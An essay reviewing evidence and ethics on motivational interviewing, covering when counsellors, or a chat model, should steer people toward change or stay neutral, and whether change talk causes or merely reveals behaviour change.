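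In the fourth study, 87 students weighed up improving either their time management, which most students had already decided to do, or their creativity, which most had not. The next day Nenkov and Gollwitzer emailed each student a link to a website with advice on that goal. The website was visited by 28 per cent of the time management group and 9 per cent of the creativity group. The weighing may have affected behaviour, or students may simply be more interested in time management. None of the four studies included people who skipped the weighing, so the before-and-after ratings are better evidence than the website visits.

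*The effects of pre-intervention mindset induction on a brief intervention* (Büchele, Keller and colleagues, 2020), a later trial from the same line of research, applied the idea to drinking again. It randomly assigned 66 students with risky drinking to one of two writing tasks, neither about alcohol. One group weighed the pros and cons of an unresolved problem with another person. The other planned when, where and how to carry out something they had already decided to do. All the students then received the same brief alcohol counselling. Büchele and colleagues expected weighing pros and cons to make students more open to the counselling. At the four-week follow-up, which 64 students completed, those who had weighed a problem were drinking more than before and those who had planned were drinking less.

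The counsellors, who did not know which task a student had done, also saw more resistance in students who had weighed a problem, although they rated only 26 students. Büchele and colleagues stopped recruiting early, partly because one group's drinking had risen, and stopping at such a point tends to exaggerate an effect. The trial suggests that a weighing frame of mind can interfere with alcohol counselling. But both groups completed a decisional balance about alcohol as part of the brief counselling, so the trial did not compare counselling with and without one.

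### Evidence from longer treatment

Most of these studies tested a single session or exercise, usually with students. *Therapist effects on client drinking across four motivational interviewing sessions* (Magill, Stout and Apodaca, 2012) studied adults with alcohol use disorders who received up to four sessions of motivational interviewing over 12 weeks in Project MATCH, a large American treatment trial. It compared therapists' attention to the client's ambivalence with their emphasis on the client's commitment to change. In the full analysis, published in 2013, more emphasis on commitment was associated with better drinking outcomes. More attention to ambivalence was associated with heavier drinking among outpatients. Among people who had just left residential treatment, this association appeared only in those who had not yet decided to change.

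This fits Nenkov and Gollwitzer's pattern, but therapists were free to choose what to emphasise. They may have spent longer on ambivalence with clients who had more of it, and those clients would probably have drunk more anyway. The same problem affects a five-year study in which people recovering from alcohol problems were twice as likely to stay in remission if they had not weighed the pros and cons of drinking during their first year. People who are still deciding whether to drink are presumably at greater risk of relapse to begin with.

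The trial that Miller and Rose cite to support steering talk toward change also comes closest to testing Rogers's own method. In that trial, Sellman and colleagues (2001) added either motivational interviewing or nondirective counselling to usual treatment for people with alcohol dependence in New Zealand. The nondirective counselling group did worse than the motivational interviewing group, and after six months was doing no better than people who had usual treatment alone.

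If accepted clients reliably found their own way, the nondirective group should have done better than usual treatment, and it did not. This is evidence against Rogers for people with alcohol dependence. It is stronger than anything in the decisional balance trials because the counselling lasted longer and both groups had a counsellor, but it comes from a single trial. *Fresh Start*, a pilot trial with young hazardous drinkers, notes in its review of earlier research that motivational interviewing usually does about as well as other active treatments, so an advantage over another form of counselling is unusual and needs repeating.

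### When weaker commitment is the right result

Defenders of even reflection can accept all of these findings and still reject the conclusion. If someone weighs a change fairly and becomes less committed to it, the procedure has failed only if the change was the right goal. The students in Nenkov and Gollwitzer's studies considered decisions such as whether to change their major, get a gym membership or break up with a partner. A student who feels less sure about a break-up after thinking it through has not obviously made a mistake.

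The likelihood ratings support this reply. Undecided students treated the arguments for and against their goal alike, while decided students inflated one side. The apparent damage to motivation may therefore be a fairer view of the options. Nobody checked which students' predictions came true, so the undecided ones may instead have been too pessimistic.

The alcohol trials could not have detected a good decision to keep drinking as before, because they measured drinks, binges and problems and counted a reduction in each as success. To test Janis and Mann's claim, researchers would have to randomly assign undecided people to an even or a one-sided conversation, wait for them to choose, and ask them a year later whether they were glad of the choice. The one-sided conversation might well produce both more change and more regret.

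The reply works better for some decisions than for others. Few people would want a counsellor to be neutral with a drunk driver, and most would be glad if heavy-drinking students drank less. Weighing both sides can also change a person's mind without teaching them anything. The students in the 2006 trial already knew what they liked about drinking, and if Carey and colleagues are right, the exercise drew their attention to it. When someone has asked for help to drink less, a conversation that leaves them less willing to try has failed by their own standard.

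## The case for steering only toward a goal the person has chosen

On the conditional view, a listener should reflect selectively only when there is a legitimate goal to steer toward, and should otherwise give both sides equal attention. For example, the listener can favour statements about cutting down when a person has asked for help to drink less, but should reflect both sides when a person is wondering whether to have children. The listener has to decide deliberately which situation applies, because a listener who doesn't think about it may still favour one side.

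Miller holds this view as a limit on his own method. In *Equipoise and Equanimity in Motivational Interviewing* (2012), he imagines six people and considers how far he would want to influence each.

| Person | Miller's inclination |
|---|---|
| Someone deciding whether to have children | Stay out of it |
| An adolescent considering whether to use condoms | Somewhat drawn to steering |
| A man injecting heroin mixed with methamphetamine | Steer, particularly in an addiction clinic |
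| A drunk driver | Steer, because other people are in danger |
| A soldier playing Russian roulette in his spare time | Steer, with more urgency |
| A sex offender considering new victims | Steer |

Several things change at once along this scale, including the danger to the person, the danger to others and what the counsellor's employer expects, and Miller doesn't separate them. None of the six people has told the counsellor what they want, so the scale shows when a counsellor might feel entitled to influence someone, not what that person has chosen. Anyone who thinks that only a chosen goal justifies steering has to explain why steering the drunk driver can seem justified.

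Miller uses "equipoise" for the decision not to favour either outcome. He distinguishes it from equanimity, a balanced manner free of strong advocacy and displays of expertise, which he wants from counsellors in every session. A counsellor trying to talk a man out of injecting drugs can have equanimity without equipoise. A chat model could likewise ask calmly and courteously about only one side of a decision, and users might mistake its tone for neutrality.

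Miller borrows the "waitress test" from Theresa Moyers to help counsellors decide whether to stay neutral. The counsellor imagines a waitress who works on her feet ten hours a day and whose taxes help to pay the counsellor's salary, and asks whether she would be content for the counsellor to have no opinion about this client's choice. She would presumably object for the drunk driver but not for the prospective parent. The test is a useful reminder that a counsellor's neutrality may harm other people. But the waitress has her own interests, and as a taxpayer she might want an injured worker off benefits sooner than is good for him.

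### Why neutrality takes knowledge

Miller thinks equipoise requires more than keeping one's opinions to oneself. He believes people talk themselves into change. If they do, a listener who takes more interest in one side of a decision will influence it without meaning to.

Suppose a woman says she would love to teach a child to swim but would hate to give up travelling for work. A counsellor who enjoyed raising his own children asks what else she would like to teach a child. He reflects her answer warmly, and his closing summary has three sentences about children and one about travel. He has offered no opinion and probably believes he has been neutral.

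A counsellor who knows about change talk can watch for this. Miller recommends a decisional balance here, in which the counsellor also affirms and summarises both sides evenly.

It is harder to tell whether the counsellor has succeeded in staying neutral. Miller (2012) raises this problem in *Comments on "MI in Equipoise"* and points out that leaving the client undecided can't be the sign of success. He suggests that the sign might be that the client reaches a decision and no longer feels torn about it. But a client could feel equally settled after the counsellor had steered them, so this would show that the conversation was useful without showing that it was neutral.

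### Why the method can't set its own limits

Miller and Rollnick (2009), in *Ten Things that Motivational Interviewing Is Not*, say it would be unethical to use the method to sell a product, fill private treatment beds or obtain consent for research. Black and Forsberg (2020), in *Ethical challenges in the Applications of Motivational Interviewing in HIV Care*, examined whether the method itself rules out such uses. They concluded that neither its "spirit", the attitudes it requires of a counsellor, nor its technique is enough to rule them out.

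Respect for autonomy is part of the spirit of motivational interviewing, but it permits too much. A bookmaker could respect a thrill-seeker's wishes while encouraging him to place bets he will probably lose. Respect for autonomy may also rule out acceptable steering, since Black and Forsberg think a counsellor may steer people toward telling a sexual partner about an HIV infection they would prefer to hide.

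Compassion requires the counsellor to pursue the client's welfare. This rules out steering by the bookmaker, but not by an oncologist who sincerely but wrongly believes that another cycle of chemotherapy would benefit a patient. If the oncologist is right and the patient still refuses, compassion is a reason to steer the patient toward treatment and respect for autonomy is a reason not to, but the method has no rule for choosing between them.

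A defender could reply that the technique has a built-in safeguard, since Miller and Rollnick have argued that it has no basis to work unless the change fits the client's own goals or values. Black and Forsberg doubt this, because reinforcing any statement might influence behaviour, whether or not the statement expresses a deeply held value. They also think that even if the claim is true, the standard is easy to meet, since the thrill-seeker does value thrills.

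The reasons for steering must therefore come from outside the method. Black and Forsberg would consider how much the client or others stand to gain, how likely the conversation is to respect the client's autonomy, and the social and institutional setting. They also warn against leaving the judgement to individual counsellors or institutions, which would apply to a chat model and its developer too.

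### Three cases from HIV care

Black and Forsberg's first case is pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), antiretroviral medication that people without HIV take daily to reduce their risk of infection. They think counsellors may generally steer ambivalent clients toward it, because it benefits most people who take it and reduces infections in the community. But if many people take PrEP, others may feel protected and stop using condoms, which also prevent other infections. Whether steering is permissible therefore depends partly on things outside the conversation, such as public education, accessible sexual health clinics and help with taking the medication regularly.

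Taking HIV medication as prescribed benefits both the patient and the community, but taking it irregularly raises the risk that the virus will become resistant to the drug. For some patients who take it irregularly, Black and Forsberg tentatively suggest replacing the goal of better adherence with the goal of deciding whether to take the medication at all. If a patient firmly opposes regular use, a counsellor might even be justified in steering them toward stopping, perhaps temporarily.

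Black and Forsberg think counsellors may always steer clients toward disclosing their infection to people they might infect, such as sexual partners or people who share their needles. Weighing the pros and cons would make silence look like a legitimate option. When there is no risk of transmission, Black and Forsberg generally favour a balanced discussion, because telling relatives can bring support but also stigma, violence or even death.

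They also prefer a balanced discussion when a dying patient is deciding whether to tell the family, though an earlier paper qualifies this. In *Using motivational interviewing to facilitate death talk in end-of-life care*, Black and Helgason (2018) compare staying neutral to walking a tightrope, because a counsellor who promises neutrality and then steers has violated the patient's autonomy. They consider mistakes in steering less serious. Black and Helgason conclude that it may be better to steer toward disclosure, provided that the counsellor explains the aim and methods and the patient consents.

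This is a better argument for honesty than for steering. A counsellor who can't stay neutral could admit it without making disclosure the aim.

### Organ donors and their families

The closest model for switching between steering and neutrality comes from work with people who have agreed to donate a kidney or part of their liver. In *Research on MI in Equipoise*, Zuckoff and Dew (2012) write that more than 95 per cent of living donors say they would donate again, but 24 per cent report significant psychological distress afterwards. Doubts that persist after someone has agreed to donate are the only consistent predictor of poor psychological and social outcomes. Zuckoff and Dew therefore designed two telephone sessions to resolve those doubts in whichever direction the donor preferred.

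The counsellor begins in equipoise. She promises that neither the family nor the transplant team will hear what the donor says, asks how the donor came to the decision, and explores the reasons on both sides. What she does next depends on where the donor stands:

- If the donor wants to go ahead but has lingering fears, she steers toward donating.
- If the donor is leaning against it or has had a change of heart, she steers toward withdrawing.
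- If the donor is truly undecided, she stays neutral and explores both sides.

A randomised trial of the programme then enrolled 113 prospective donors. Ambivalence fell most among those who had the sessions, although this result was on the edge of statistical significance. Three months after surgery they also reported less pain and fatigue than donors who had received health education or only standard care. The trial tested the programme as a whole, so it can't show whether the benefit came from switching between steering and neutrality.

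Deciding whether to donate a dead relative's organs is a harder case because the person who benefits is a stranger. Black and Forsberg (2014) conclude that using motivational interviewing to steer families toward consent would be permissible despite some risk of manipulation. They propose trials in countries where donation has widespread public support. DeCamp, of the Anschutz Medical Campus, says in an article by Kusterbeck that clinicians in these conversations should primarily serve the values of the patient and family, and not necessarily promote donation.

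The disagreement is about whose goal counts. Wide public support for donation makes it more likely that a particular family would favour it, but doesn't show that this family does. A counsellor could find out by asking, as Zuckoff and Dew's counsellors do.

### Goals that are vague, imposed or abandoned

People often don't have a clear goal when a conversation starts. Wagner (2012), in *Client-centered Direction*, thinks this matters less than many counsellors suppose. He says counsellor and client can start with a goal as broad as a better life or less stress, then agree on specific changes as they identify what stands in the way. He adds that a goal can stop motivating a person who feels that someone else imposed it.

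The Sunday-night user might say only that they want to sleep better. A model could then steer toward better sleep without assuming that the user wants to drink less. But if it asked about alcohol before work, noise or worry, it would largely choose the specific goal for the user.

Sometimes an employer, insurer or court sets the goal. Miller and Rollnick accept using motivational interviewing with clients forced into treatment, provided the change is in the client's own interest. A stricter rule, that the client must have chosen the goal free of pressure, would exclude many people. Wells-Parker (1994) observes in *Mandated Treatment* that people who enter alcohol treatment "voluntarily" may be responding to an employer, relatives or failing health.

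According to *Coerced addiction treatment*, studies have linked self-chosen motivation to better attendance and less drug use during treatment. They have linked motivation from outside pressure to poorer attendance in methadone programmes but longer stays in some other kinds of treatment. These are associations, and people who chose treatment for themselves may have differed in other ways from the start.

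A trial in Alberta, Canada, shows why it matters who sets the goal. *Motivational Interviewing for Workers with Disabling Musculoskeletal Disorders* (Park, Esmail and colleagues, 2017) reports on 728 injured workers at the main rehabilitation provider for the province's Workers' Compensation Board, which pays injured workers' benefits. The researchers randomly assigned 12 clinicians either to add motivational interviewing to the usual programme or to continue as before. Among workers without a job to return to, 21.6 per cent of the motivational interviewing group were going back to work when they left the programme, compared with 9.5 per cent of the others. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, the estimates still favoured motivational interviewing but were too imprecise to rule out no effect.

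Going back to work may well have been good for these people, since the chance of ever returning falls steeply after three months away, but it also reduces what the board pays. The result would therefore be a success if the workers had wanted to return, but worrying if some of them were not ready. An insurer that offered claimants a chatbot would create the same problem. The model should treat returning to work as the insurer's goal, and tell the user so, until the user adopts it.

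People also abandon goals. If a smoker writes on his third day without cigarettes that he no longer wants to quit, the message could be ordinary sustain talk or a real change of mind. A listener who always treats such messages as sustain talk will keep steering people who have withdrawn permission, while one who never does will give up on people at their first bad craving. The model can ask, "Is this a rough day, or have you changed your mind about quitting?" It should not review all the pros and cons unless the smoker wants that, since Miller warns that such a review may undermine people whose commitment is shaky.

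Danger to others is the clearest exception to the rule that a counsellor should steer only toward a goal the person has chosen. A counsellor may favour change for Miller's drunk driver, or for Black and Forsberg's client who hides a risk of infection, whether or not that person wants it. The exception also covers animals. Gates, Phythian and Britt (2026) point out in *From Persuasion to Partnership* that vets have duties to an animal that can't take part in the conversation, while the owner has to make the changes.

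The exception should cover only serious and fairly likely harm to others. Most choices affect somebody, as divorce affects children and smoking affects a household, so a broad exception would leave the rule with few cases to cover. When the exception does apply, a model should usually do more than choose its reflections carefully. If a user who has been drinking is about to drive home, the model should tell them not to.

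### A procedure for a model

A developer who accepted the conditional view could have a model follow these steps:

1. Find the goal. If the user hasn't said what they want, ask, and accept a broad answer.
2. Check the goal. Consider whose idea it was, who benefits, and whether it could seriously harm the user or anyone else. Ask if any of this is unclear and matters.
3. Reflect both sides evenly until the user has settled on a goal, and keep questions and summaries balanced too.
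4. Before steering, say which way the conversation will lean, and let the user object.
5. Reflect the reasons for the chosen goal more fully, and go back to the second step if the user has second thoughts or mentions something that changes the picture.

Under the policy based on Miller's advice, the model also asked users what they wanted, but starting with its first reply, it put the reason to change last. This procedure would not allow that until the user had chosen a goal. *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved* describes a similar order for human counsellors, who rely most on non-directive listening while agreeing on a topic and become more directional afterwards.

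The fourth step follows Black and Helgason's condition that the counsellor be open about the aim. The model can do this in one sentence, which gives users a chance to correct it if it has misread them. It could misread them because it may have only two lines of text, whereas Zuckoff and Dew's counsellors had a whole conversation in which to judge which way a donor was leaning.

### Three requests

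A user writes, "I want to quit smoking, but a cigarette is the only break I get at work." The user has named the goal, quitting would benefit them, and nobody else seems to be pushing for it. The model can reply, "A cigarette is the only break you get at work, and you want to quit. I'll focus on helping you quit, unless you'd rather weigh it up first. What makes you want to stop?" If the user had written that their employer wanted them to quit smoking, the model would first have to ask what they themselves wanted.

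Another user writes, "I keep thinking about leaving my husband. We barely talk, but the kids adore him." As in Miller's case of the prospective parent, a stranger has no business preferring either answer. The user hasn't said she wants to leave, so a model that treated leaving as the change and staying as the status quo would be taking a side. It could reply, "You and your husband barely talk, and the kids adore him. Are you trying to decide whether to leave, or would something else help more right now?"

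If she wants help deciding, the model should ask about staying with as much interest as about leaving, and remember that it has heard only her account of the marriage. If she says she made up her mind months ago and is frightened of telling him, she is like the donor with lingering fears, and the model can help her carry out her decision. If she is frightened because he hits her, the model should steer toward her safety immediately but still leave the future of the marriage to her.

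The third user writes, "I want to come off my antidepressant. I feel flat all the time, but I'm scared of ending up back where I was." Like the smoker, this user has named a goal, so a model that checked only for a chosen goal would start reflecting the reasons to stop. But some drugs are dangerous to stop suddenly, and the model hasn't been told why the doctor prescribed this one or what happened before. Steering the user toward continuing would repeat the oncologist's mistake of assuming that more treatment is good for the patient.

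Here the model can make the decision itself the goal, as Black and Forsberg suggest for some patients who take HIV medication irregularly. It could reply, "You feel flat all the time, and you're scared of ending up back where you were. I'm happy to go through both sides with you. The one thing I'll push for is talking to your prescriber before you change the dose." The model then stays neutral on whether the user should stop the drug, while openly steering how they go about it. If the user and the prescriber later agree on a plan for coming off the drug, the goal is settled, and the model can help with it as it would help the smoker.

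## Does talk about change cause change or reveal it?

Reflecting a smoker's reasons to quit is useful only if voicing those reasons makes quitting more likely. Miller thinks it does, and that a user who writes "I'm not giving up my Sunday drink" becomes a little more attached to the drink by writing it. But the user may have decided weeks ago and only be reporting that decision to the model. In that case, getting them to say it less often would not change their drinking.

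If talk causes change, a listener who dwells on the reasons to drink may do harm, and one who reflects the reasons for and against drinking equally misses a possible benefit. If talk only reveals existing motivation, steering it has no benefit, and a model may as well reflect whatever helps it understand the user.

Most of the evidence comes from process studies, in which researchers count what clients say in recorded sessions and find out months later how those clients are doing. We would expect a link between talk and later behaviour whether talk causes change or reveals it, so the size and pattern of the link are more informative than its existence.

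### Two meta-analyses of recorded sessions

*A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process* (Magill, Apodaca and colleagues, 2018) combined 36 studies with 3,025 participants. Most of the studies concerned alcohol or other drugs, and three quarters of the samples were people who had not sought treatment. The original researchers supplied raw correlations for 34 of the 36 samples, so the analysis did not depend on which results they had chosen to report.

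*The Technical Hypothesis of Motivational Interviewing* (Magill, Gaume and colleagues, 2014) had combined 12 studies with 1,004 participants four years earlier. The table compares the two sets of correlations. "MI-consistent" behaviour is what the method prescribes, such as open questions, reflections and affirmations. "MI-inconsistent" behaviour includes confronting, warning and giving unrequested advice. In the last three rows, a positive figure means that more of that kind of talk was associated with more drinking, drug use or other problem behaviour later.

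| Link | 2014 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| MI-consistent behaviour and change talk | .26 | .55 |
| MI-consistent behaviour and sustain talk | .10 (not significant) | .40 |
| MI-inconsistent behaviour and change talk | −.17 | Not significant |
| MI-inconsistent behaviour and sustain talk | .07 | .16 |
| Change talk and worse outcome | −.06 (not significant) | About zero |
| Sustain talk and worse outcome | .24 | .19 |
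| Balance of talk in favour of change and worse outcome | −.12 | −.16 |

The 2018 analysis measured the balance as the percentage of change talk. The 2014 analysis mostly used average ratings of how strongly clients committed themselves, so the two figures in the last row are not quite comparable. Because the analyses also share some studies, their agreement is not independent confirmation.

Sustain talk is linked to outcomes more consistently than change talk is. People who argued more against change did worse in 22 of the 24 groups for which the 2018 analysis had figures. More change talk went with better outcomes in 14 groups and worse outcomes in 10, which is close to what chance would produce. *Temporal pathways of change in two randomized controlled trials*, a study from Goa in India, also links better drinking outcomes to less sustain talk rather than more change talk. It cites a separate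 meta-analysis by Pace and colleagues that reached the same conclusion.

This fits poorly with Miller's theory, in which people change mainly because they hear themselves argue for change. One explanation is that a client facing a counsellor who hopes they will drink less can easily say encouraging things out of politeness, whereas "I don't plan to stop" is harder to say and probably more sincere. If so, sustain talk predicts outcomes because it is better evidence of what people already intend.

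Ratings of counsellors' empathy did not predict outcomes in the 2018 analysis either, although in Miller's early study the most empathic of nine counsellors had the most success. The counsellors in the later trials were trained and supervised, and their average empathy score was 4.3 out of 5. Hardly any of them were cold, so researchers can't tell from these trials how a cold counsellor affects clients.

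### What a correlation of .19 means

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other. For sustain talk and later behaviour:

.19 × .19 = .036, or 3.6 per cent

The other 96.4 per cent of the differences between people's outcomes has nothing to do, statistically, with how much sustain talk they produced.

If 200 drinkers were split into two equal groups by how much sustain talk they produced, about 56 of the 100 who produced more would be in the heavier-drinking half at follow-up, compared with about 44 of the 100 who produced less. This assumes that sustain talk and drinking at follow-up both follow a bell curve. Anyone who used sustain talk to predict which half a client would end up in would be wrong about 44 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no correlation.

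The correlation for the percentage of change talk is slightly weaker, at −.16, and accounts for 2.6 per cent of the variation. The first link in the chain is weaker still. Magill and colleagues found a correlation of only .11 between the share of a counsellor's behaviour that was MI-consistent and the percentage of change talk. If both links were causal, and the counsellor influenced the outcome only through talk, multiplying them would give the effect of the whole chain:

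.11 × −.16 = −.02

That is close to nothing, though the true figure may be larger, because the counsellors were so similar that the studies had little chance to detect the effect of their behaviour. Still, these data give no reason to expect a large benefit from getting users to talk more in favour of change.

### Why counts can mislead

The correlations of .55 and .40 are much larger than .11, but they use session totals, which can rise together just because a session is longer. Suppose one counsellor makes 10 reflections in 20 minutes and hears six statements for change and four against. Another makes 30 reflections in an hour and hears 18 for and 12 against. The longer session has more of all three, but 60 per cent of the statements favour change in both sessions, and nothing suggests that any reflection prompted any statement.

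Magill and colleagues accept that differences in session length may explain part of these correlations, though they don't think length explains them entirely. Their 2014 analysis suggests that length could explain a large part. The average correlation between MI-consistent behaviour and change talk was .52 in studies that used session totals, but .09 in studies that looked at what the client said directly after the counsellor spoke. For sustain talk, the averages were .24 and −.01, and neither was statistically significant.

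Another reason these figures tell us little about selective reflection is that a reflection counts as MI-consistent whether it favours change or drinking. "Drinking is ruining your sleep" and "Drinking is the only thing that gets you through Sunday night" each add one to the total. A counsellor who reflected mainly reasons to change could therefore have the same score as one who reflected mainly reasons to drink.

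Percentages adjust for the length of a session but ignore the order of a client's statements. A client who begins with ten reasons to drink and finishes with ten reasons to cut down scores 50 per cent. So does a client who does the reverse, though most counsellors would much prefer the first. Magill and colleagues think success may depend on whether clients resolve their ambivalence or only explore it, which a total can't show. They therefore don't advise counsellors to avoid sustain talk, even though it was the better predictor of outcomes.

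The percentages also offer little support for some standard advice. The share of a counsellor's reflections that were complex correlated only .05 with the percentage of change talk. The ratio of reflections to questions was not significantly related to that percentage, although trainers commonly recommend two reflections for every question.

### Strength and kinds of talk

Counts also leave out how strongly people speak. In *Client Commitment Language During Motivational Interviewing Predicts Drug Use Outcomes*, Amrhein, Miller and colleagues (2003) rated the strength of commitment to change in what clients said during treatment for drug problems. Clients who expressed stronger commitment when discussing a plan for change were later abstinent on a larger proportion of days. Stronger statements of desire, ability, need and reasons to change predicted stronger commitment, but commitment predicted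 abstinence better than any of them did. Amrhein and colleagues suggested that these other kinds of talk influence behaviour through commitment.

The sessions came from a trial that complicates this interpretation. *Motivational interviewing in drug abuse services* (2003) reports that researchers randomly assigned 152 outpatients and 56 inpatients to receive or not receive a single motivational interview on top of their usual treatment. Both groups became much more abstinent, and the interview made no difference to their drug use. So commitment in the interview predicted abstinence even though the interview did not increase abstinence on average. We would expect this if clients were revealing a determination that they would have had anyway.

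An average effect of zero can also occur when an interview helps some clients and harms others. Following Miller's manual, therapists in this trial pressed clients for a plan, which may have made some back away from change. If so, the interview may have weakened their commitment while strengthening that of other clients.

Amrhein and colleagues also found that clients who had been dishonest on a written checklist about their drug use spoke with about as little commitment as those who kept using drugs. Their speech seems to have revealed something they hid on the checklist. That makes talk a useful sign of motivation, but it is not evidence that talk changes motivation.

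Later studies have not consistently singled out commitment. In their 2014 review, Gaume and colleagues describe 54 recorded sessions with homeless adolescents who used alcohol or drugs. Statements about not wanting to change, or being unable to, were rare but strongly predicted less abstinence one and three months later. Reasons for change predicted less substance use at one month, while statements of commitment did not predict outcomes. *How does brief motivational intervention work?* (Gaume, Bertholet and colleagues, 2012) reports that change talk as a whole did not predict drinking among young men, but statements of ability, desire and need did.

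Apodaca, Borsari and colleagues (2014), in *Sustain Talk Predicts Poorer Outcomes among Mandated College Student Drinkers*, separated commitment and taking steps from the other kinds of talk. Only the other kinds of sustain talk, such as reasons to drink and doubts about stopping, predicted outcomes. Students who said they would carry on drinking did no worse than the rest. A researcher who tests seven kinds of talk against several outcomes will usually find that at least one predicts something, so a result for any single kind doesn't deserve much confidence until it has been repeatedly replicated.

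The evidence that the strength of change talk matters is somewhat better. In *Under what conditions?*, Gaume, Magill and colleagues (2013) analysed 174 coded sessions from a Swiss trial of brief counselling for heavy-drinking young men. Men whose change talk was stronger on average were drinking less three months later. In a later analysis of the same sessions, the number of change talk statements did not predict drinking. But strength averages often combine change talk with sustain talk (statements against change), so sustain talk may account for part of the difference.

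### Testing the whole chain

The studies above mostly examined one link at a time. In *From in-session behaviors to drinking outcomes*, Moyers, Martin and colleagues (2009) tested the whole sequence from counsellor behaviour to change talk to drinking, using 118 sessions of the four-session version of motivational interviewing in Project MATCH. Certain counsellor behaviours predicted change talk, both over a whole session and from one utterance to the next. Change talk in turn predicted less drinking, and it statistically accounted for part of the relationship between counsellor behaviour and drinking. Moyers and colleagues proposed that selectively drawing out and reinforcing change talk is an active ingredient of the method.

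This is the most direct support for Miller's theory among the process studies, but it is fragile. CASAA's *Project PREMIR*, a summary from the University of New Mexico research centre, describes evidence for the chain at the end of treatment but also reports that change talk explained little of the variation in drinking. In the raw figures that Magill and colleagues collected for this sample, the correlation between change talk and worse drinking was .04. The published result may therefore depend on statistical adjustments, or on the researchers' choice of drinking measure and follow-up date.

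A mediation analysis like this one can't establish that client talk influences drinking. It estimates how client talk varies with counsellor behaviour, and how drinking varies with client talk among clients whose counsellors behaved alike, then multiplies the two estimates. Nobody randomly assigns clients an amount of change talk, so something else may cause both the talk and the drinking. CASAA reasonably argues that even a small influence is worth having if the counsellor can control it, since counsellors can't control many of the other things that affect drinking, but this assumes that the influence exists.

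Such a calculation can give a small result, as it does for the Swiss trial. Gaume, Magill and colleagues (2021) found in *Motivational Interviewing Technical and Relational Skills, Change Talk, and Alcohol Outcomes* that sessions with seven more open questions had about 1.2 more statements of sustain talk. Every 8.3 extra statements of sustain talk went with 2.1 extra drinks a week, or about a quarter of a drink per statement. Multiplying 1.2 by a quarter gives 0.3 extra drinks a week for seven more open questions, among men who typically had ten or more.

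The direction is unexpected, since open questions are supposed to help. The questions may have invited the men to defend their drinking, but counsellors may also have asked more questions when a man was reluctant to change, and session totals are consistent with both explanations.

### Differences between counsellors and clients

The chain may hold for some counsellors and clients but not others. In the 2013 analysis of the Swiss sessions, Gaume and colleagues found that stronger change talk linked counsellors' behaviour to reduced drinking only when the counsellors had more experience of motivational interviewing and the men had more severe alcohol problems. Motivational interviewing aims to resolve ambivalence, and someone who sees no problem presumably has little ambivalence to resolve. The trial recruited men during compulsory army conscription, and most were not considering drinking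 less.

In the 2021 analysis, how counsellors' technique was associated with sustain talk depended on their empathy. When counsellors had low empathy ratings, sessions with seven more open questions had 3.5 more statements of sustain talk, and the pattern was similar for simple reflections. When ratings were high, sessions with four more complex reflections had 2.1 fewer statements of sustain talk. Gaume and colleagues also examined what men said immediately after each reflection, and found that sustain talk followed complex reflections more often than expected by chance only when counsellors were less empathic.

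If this is a real effect, a listener who repeats people's words without seeming to understand them may provoke the arguments that Miller wants to avoid. Empathy would also matter, even though it does not predict outcomes by itself. But raters may judge counsellors as more empathic because their clients are agreeable, in which case the rating would partly describe the client.

The broader evidence for such differences is weak. Magill and colleagues found similar correlations for people who were seeking treatment and people who were not. Counsellor empathy explained some of the disagreement between studies, but the average links between counsellor behaviour and client talk were about the same size at higher and lower levels of empathy. Very few groups had counsellors with low empathy ratings, so the comparison could easily have missed a difference. The Swiss results still need replication,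 especially because both analyses used the same men.

### Four rival explanations

Clients may voice less sustain talk and do better afterwards because they arrived more motivated. *Motivation for Change and Alcoholism Treatment* reports that motivation at the start of treatment was the strongest predictor of later drinking among Project MATCH outpatients. A motivated client will probably argue less for drinking, and drink less, whatever the counsellor reflects.

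Researchers can measure motivation beforehand and compare clients who started with similar scores. The two studies with the clearest results for sustain talk, by Apodaca and colleagues and by Gaume and colleagues, adjusted for previous drinking but not for readiness to change. Even a study that adjusted for readiness would miss whatever the questionnaire missed, as Amrhein's dishonest clients illustrate. Tracking how each client's talk shifts over a session is better, because motivation that was fixed on arrival can't explain a shift, though a decision the client made silently during the session still could.

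Severity could also explain the link. People who drink more have more to defend, and they are likely to drink more at follow-up too. The statistical adjustments are more persuasive here. Apodaca and colleagues followed 92 American students whose university had sent them for counselling, mostly after a medical evaluation for intoxication. Even after adjustment for sex, previous drinking and session length, students who produced more sustain talk had more heavy drinking days and more alcohol-related problems at three and twelve months. Change talk predicted none of the outcomes, even though the students produced more than twice as much of it as sustain talk. The Swiss analysis also found that sustain talk predicted drinking among men who had started at similar levels.

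Severity may have hidden a benefit of change talk in some studies, since heavy drinkers have more reasons to stop and are also likely to drink more later. In the raw figures from the Swiss trial, men who produced more change talk were drinking more at follow-up, with a correlation of .23. After Gaume and colleagues adjusted for previous drinking, change talk predicted neither more drinking nor less. Change talk may look useless in the meta-analyses partly because raw correlations mix its effect with severity.

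Skilled counsellors might reduce sustain talk and also help clients in some unrelated way, for example by suggesting a workable plan. Comparing clients who saw the same counsellor would remove differences between counsellors, and randomly assigning clients would keep the easier ones from all going to one counsellor. In the student study, neither MI-consistent behaviour nor ratings of the counsellors predicted drinking, so skill seems an unlikely explanation there. But all eight counsellors had similar training, and the empathy raters disagreed so much that Apodaca and colleagues discarded those scores.

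The last explanation is that therapies work mainly through what they share (psychologists call these "common factors"), such as an attentive listener, a good working relationship and the expectation of getting better. Project MATCH compared a treatment based on motivational interviewing with cognitive behavioural therapy, which taught coping skills, and with a programme based on Alcoholics Anonymous. Clients in all three cut their drinking substantially, and no treatment did much better than the others. If drawing out change talk had a powerful effect, the treatment designed around it should have done better.

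The treatment based on motivational interviewing may have had a small advantage among less motivated outpatients, where the theory would predict one. In the last month of the year after treatment, those who received it were abstinent on more days than those who received cognitive behavioural therapy, a difference of about 10 per cent.

Change talk may also be a by-product of a good relationship. Gaume and colleagues (2012) found that young men used more change talk when they had a stronger working alliance with the counsellor, but the amount of change talk did not predict their drinking six months later. The students whom raters judged to have explored their thoughts and feelings more deeply had fewer heavy drinking days at three months and drank less per occasion at twelve months. Rogers would have expected that, since he wanted clients to examine themselves honestly rather than reach any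 particular conclusion.

*Client Language as a Mediator of Motivational Interviewing* (2007) examined 45 Project MATCH sessions, which Apodaca and colleagues report came from all three treatments. More change talk and less sustain talk each predicted fewer drinks per drinking day, and less sustain talk also predicted more days of abstinence. Talk predicted drinking even though the sample included treatments with other aims. This fits the idea that talk reveals motivation, but all three treatments may also have worked by getting people to argue for change, each in its own way.

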